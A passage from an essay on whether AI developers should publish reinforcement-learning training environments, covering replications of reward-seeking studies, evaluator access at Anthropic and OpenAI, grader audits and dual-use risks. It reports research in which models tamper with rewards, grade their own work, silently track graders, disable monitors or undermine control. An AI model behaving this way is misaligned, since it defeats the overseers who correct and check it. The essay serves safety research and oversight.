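With public environments, researchers could test the prediction directly. They could train copies of one model on nested pools of environments, as Zeng and colleagues did, and measure each copy's grader gap. If the gap grew with the pool while the amount of training stayed fixed, the result would support the prediction. Repeating the experiment with repaired graders would show how much of the effect came from grader faults.

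### What outsiders have managed so far

An independent researcher has already repeated part of the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning to develop the habit, its tasks may have rewarded the habit less, or the o3 result may depend on something particular to OpenAI's training. vigji released the code, documents and outputs, so other researchers can investigate these explanations.

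Another replication shows more clearly how secrecy hinders research. OpenAI had reported that training on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien tried to repeat this without access to OpenAI's environments in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). They wrote their own scenarios and also used public environments, including one with multiple-choice medical questions. Each run had 100 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 prompts at each step, or 51,200 rollouts per run.

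The result held for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model behaved better in fields outside its training, on separate alignment tests, and when prompts told it to adopt a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their scenarios weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. With OpenAI's scenarios, they could have trained the same models on both sets to find out whether their own scenarios were the problem.

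Some questions don't require realistic software. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four small games with deliberate flaws, such as letting a model tamper with its reward or grade its own work. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Such games can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it appears in commercial training.

| Question | What outsiders can do | What requires a company's help |
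|---|---|---|
| Does cheating lead to wider misbehaviour? | Train open-weight models on public tasks with loopholes | Measure how common the loopholes are in production |
| Does training increase reward-seeking? | Compare published checkpoints of open models | Compare checkpoints of frontier models |
| Does variety increase it? | Train copies on public pools of different sizes | Test the prediction on frontier runs |
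| Does a model think about its grader without saying so? | Examine open-weight models during training | Examine closed models in their own environments |

Companies have already found worrying evidence on the last question. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic detected internal signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the Claude Opus 4.8 training rollouts it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding signal in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments without both the model weights and the training environments.

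Computing power is another obstacle. A very small model needs only a couple of rented chips, but Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete, frontier-level post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. If reward-seeking appears only after a very long training run, many universities won't be able to afford to reproduce it, even if every environment is free.

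### What publishing environments could cost

Models can learn dangerous skills in some environments. A cybersecurity environment might contain a simulated company network and a grader that rewards breaking in. If it were published, anyone with an open-weight model and enough chips could use it to train that model to attack networks. This could be worse than publishing a single attack, since the model might learn methods that work on other networks.

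Environments for teaching safety can have the same problem. An environment that rewards a model for refusing harmful requests can train it to comply with them if someone reverses the reward.

One reply is that security specialists have long shared practice networks because defenders need them too. Open-weight models also match the cyber skills of closed ones within months, so withholding an environment may only delay attackers. But a few months' delay can give people time to repair software, and nobody can recall an environment after others have downloaded it. The objection to sharing is therefore strong for the small share of environments that teach attacks or dangerous biology, but hardly applies to those that teach routine tasks such as sorting names or filing expenses.

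A broader concern is that more environments would speed up AI progress. In the earlier example, where a leader with 1,000 environments and a rival with 100 both add 500 public ones, the leader's performance rises by about 4% and the rival's by about 20%. Publishing environments would therefore do little to improve the most capable models, but it would help more developers get close to them. Someone who worries mainly about the most capable model has less reason to object than someone who worries about how many groups can build a dangerous one.

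Supporters of open environments can reply that safety researchers need them at least as much as these developers do, because the larger developers can already build their own. This is a good argument for publishing environments that safety researchers will use, such as sets with known grader faults, but a weaker one for publishing everything. A large collection of ordinary office tasks might add a lot to capabilities and little to safety research.

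Publishing a test can also ruin it, and this can do more harm with an honesty test than with a coding benchmark. If a developer trains its model on the promise-keeping scenario until the model never breaks a promise there, the model might have become more honest, or it might have learned that graders reward honesty in stories about supervisors and restricted tools. The developer can no longer use the test to tell which happened, and may release the model with more confidence than before.

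Researchers can keep tests private, generate new ones, or use tests of coding style, which are fairly resistant to this problem. A for loop and a list comprehension are both acceptable, so a developer has no correct answer to train into the model. If one pair of styles became too familiar, researchers could choose another and write new documents about it. Honesty tests are harder to replace this way because honesty has a right answer.

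### Letting evaluators inside

Companies can give outside evaluators access without publishing anything. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Such access should extend to training environments, since many employees work with them. The public may still learn little about these environments, because Anthropic could redact the details, as it did with much of METR's evidence on research acceleration.

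OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors and set rules for the scope of their work, their on-site access and when they can publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman offered.

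Two of the projects show how much depends on their scope:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control. One of its four questions is whether training encourages this.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after pretraining, including tests for reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

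Apollo's question about training is very hard to answer without opening the tasks and running the graders. A transcript can show that a model disabled a monitor, but researchers need the grader to tell whether doing so raised the model's score. The pilot's stated aims don't guarantee that Apollo can examine the graders, and by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Transluce's project covers evaluations, so even a thorough review could leave the training environments unexamined.

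Even complete access wouldn't replace public environments. An evaluator inside OpenAI can discover that a model learned to lie because of a particular grader, but researchers elsewhere can't repeat the experiment or try a different remedy. Anyone can repeat an experiment in a public environment, though the result may not apply to OpenAI's models. The two would work best together, since an evaluator could describe a fault found inside a company in enough detail for others to build a public task with the same fault.

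### Releasing old tasks and checking new ones

Developers could also publish environments they no longer use, which are still useful for studying how a model came to behave as it does. If they included when they used each task and how its pass rate changed, outsiders could look for tasks used just before a change in behaviour. Outsiders would still need checkpoints to confirm the cause.

Releasing environments after a delay of a year or so would protect much of the developer's lead. Some would still object, since old tasks can help smaller rivals and vendors may want to resell them. Exclusive contracts might also have to change. For dangerous environments, a developer could give vetted researchers access on its own computers without releasing the files.

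Shared audits of graders would reveal less than opening the environments. Auditors could examine a sample of each company's tasks and publish the share with serious faults, without describing the tasks. They would have to choose the tasks at random, because a company that picked its own sample could leave out the worst ones. If about 5% of tasks are faulty, a sample of roughly 460 would usually estimate the rate to within two percentage points. At two hours per task and $100 an hour, that would cost about $92,000, which is very little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on environments. Companies could then compare their rates and share methods for finding faults.

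A low fault rate wouldn't prove that a model had learned good habits, because one exploitable grader used in millions of rollouts could matter more than a hundred used once each. Auditors would also need to know how often each task appeared in training and how often it rewarded an exploit.

Governments could pay for environments built for safety research. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for work on agents that exploit rewards, hide their abilities during training or behave differently afterwards. It also proposes building deliberately misaligned agents as controlled test cases. Public environments with known faults would suit this work, because researchers could train one copy of a model in the faulty environment and another in a corrected version.

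At vendors' prices, ten copies of complex office programs would cost about $3 million, and 2,000 tasks at $1,000 each would add $2 million. The computing could easily cost more. Training on four pools of different sizes, with and without grader faults, would take eight runs. If each run cost, say, $1.5 million, roughly the estimated chip cost of the whole INTELLECT-3 project, the eight would cost $12 million. Most universities would be unable to run the experiment if a programme paid only for the environments.
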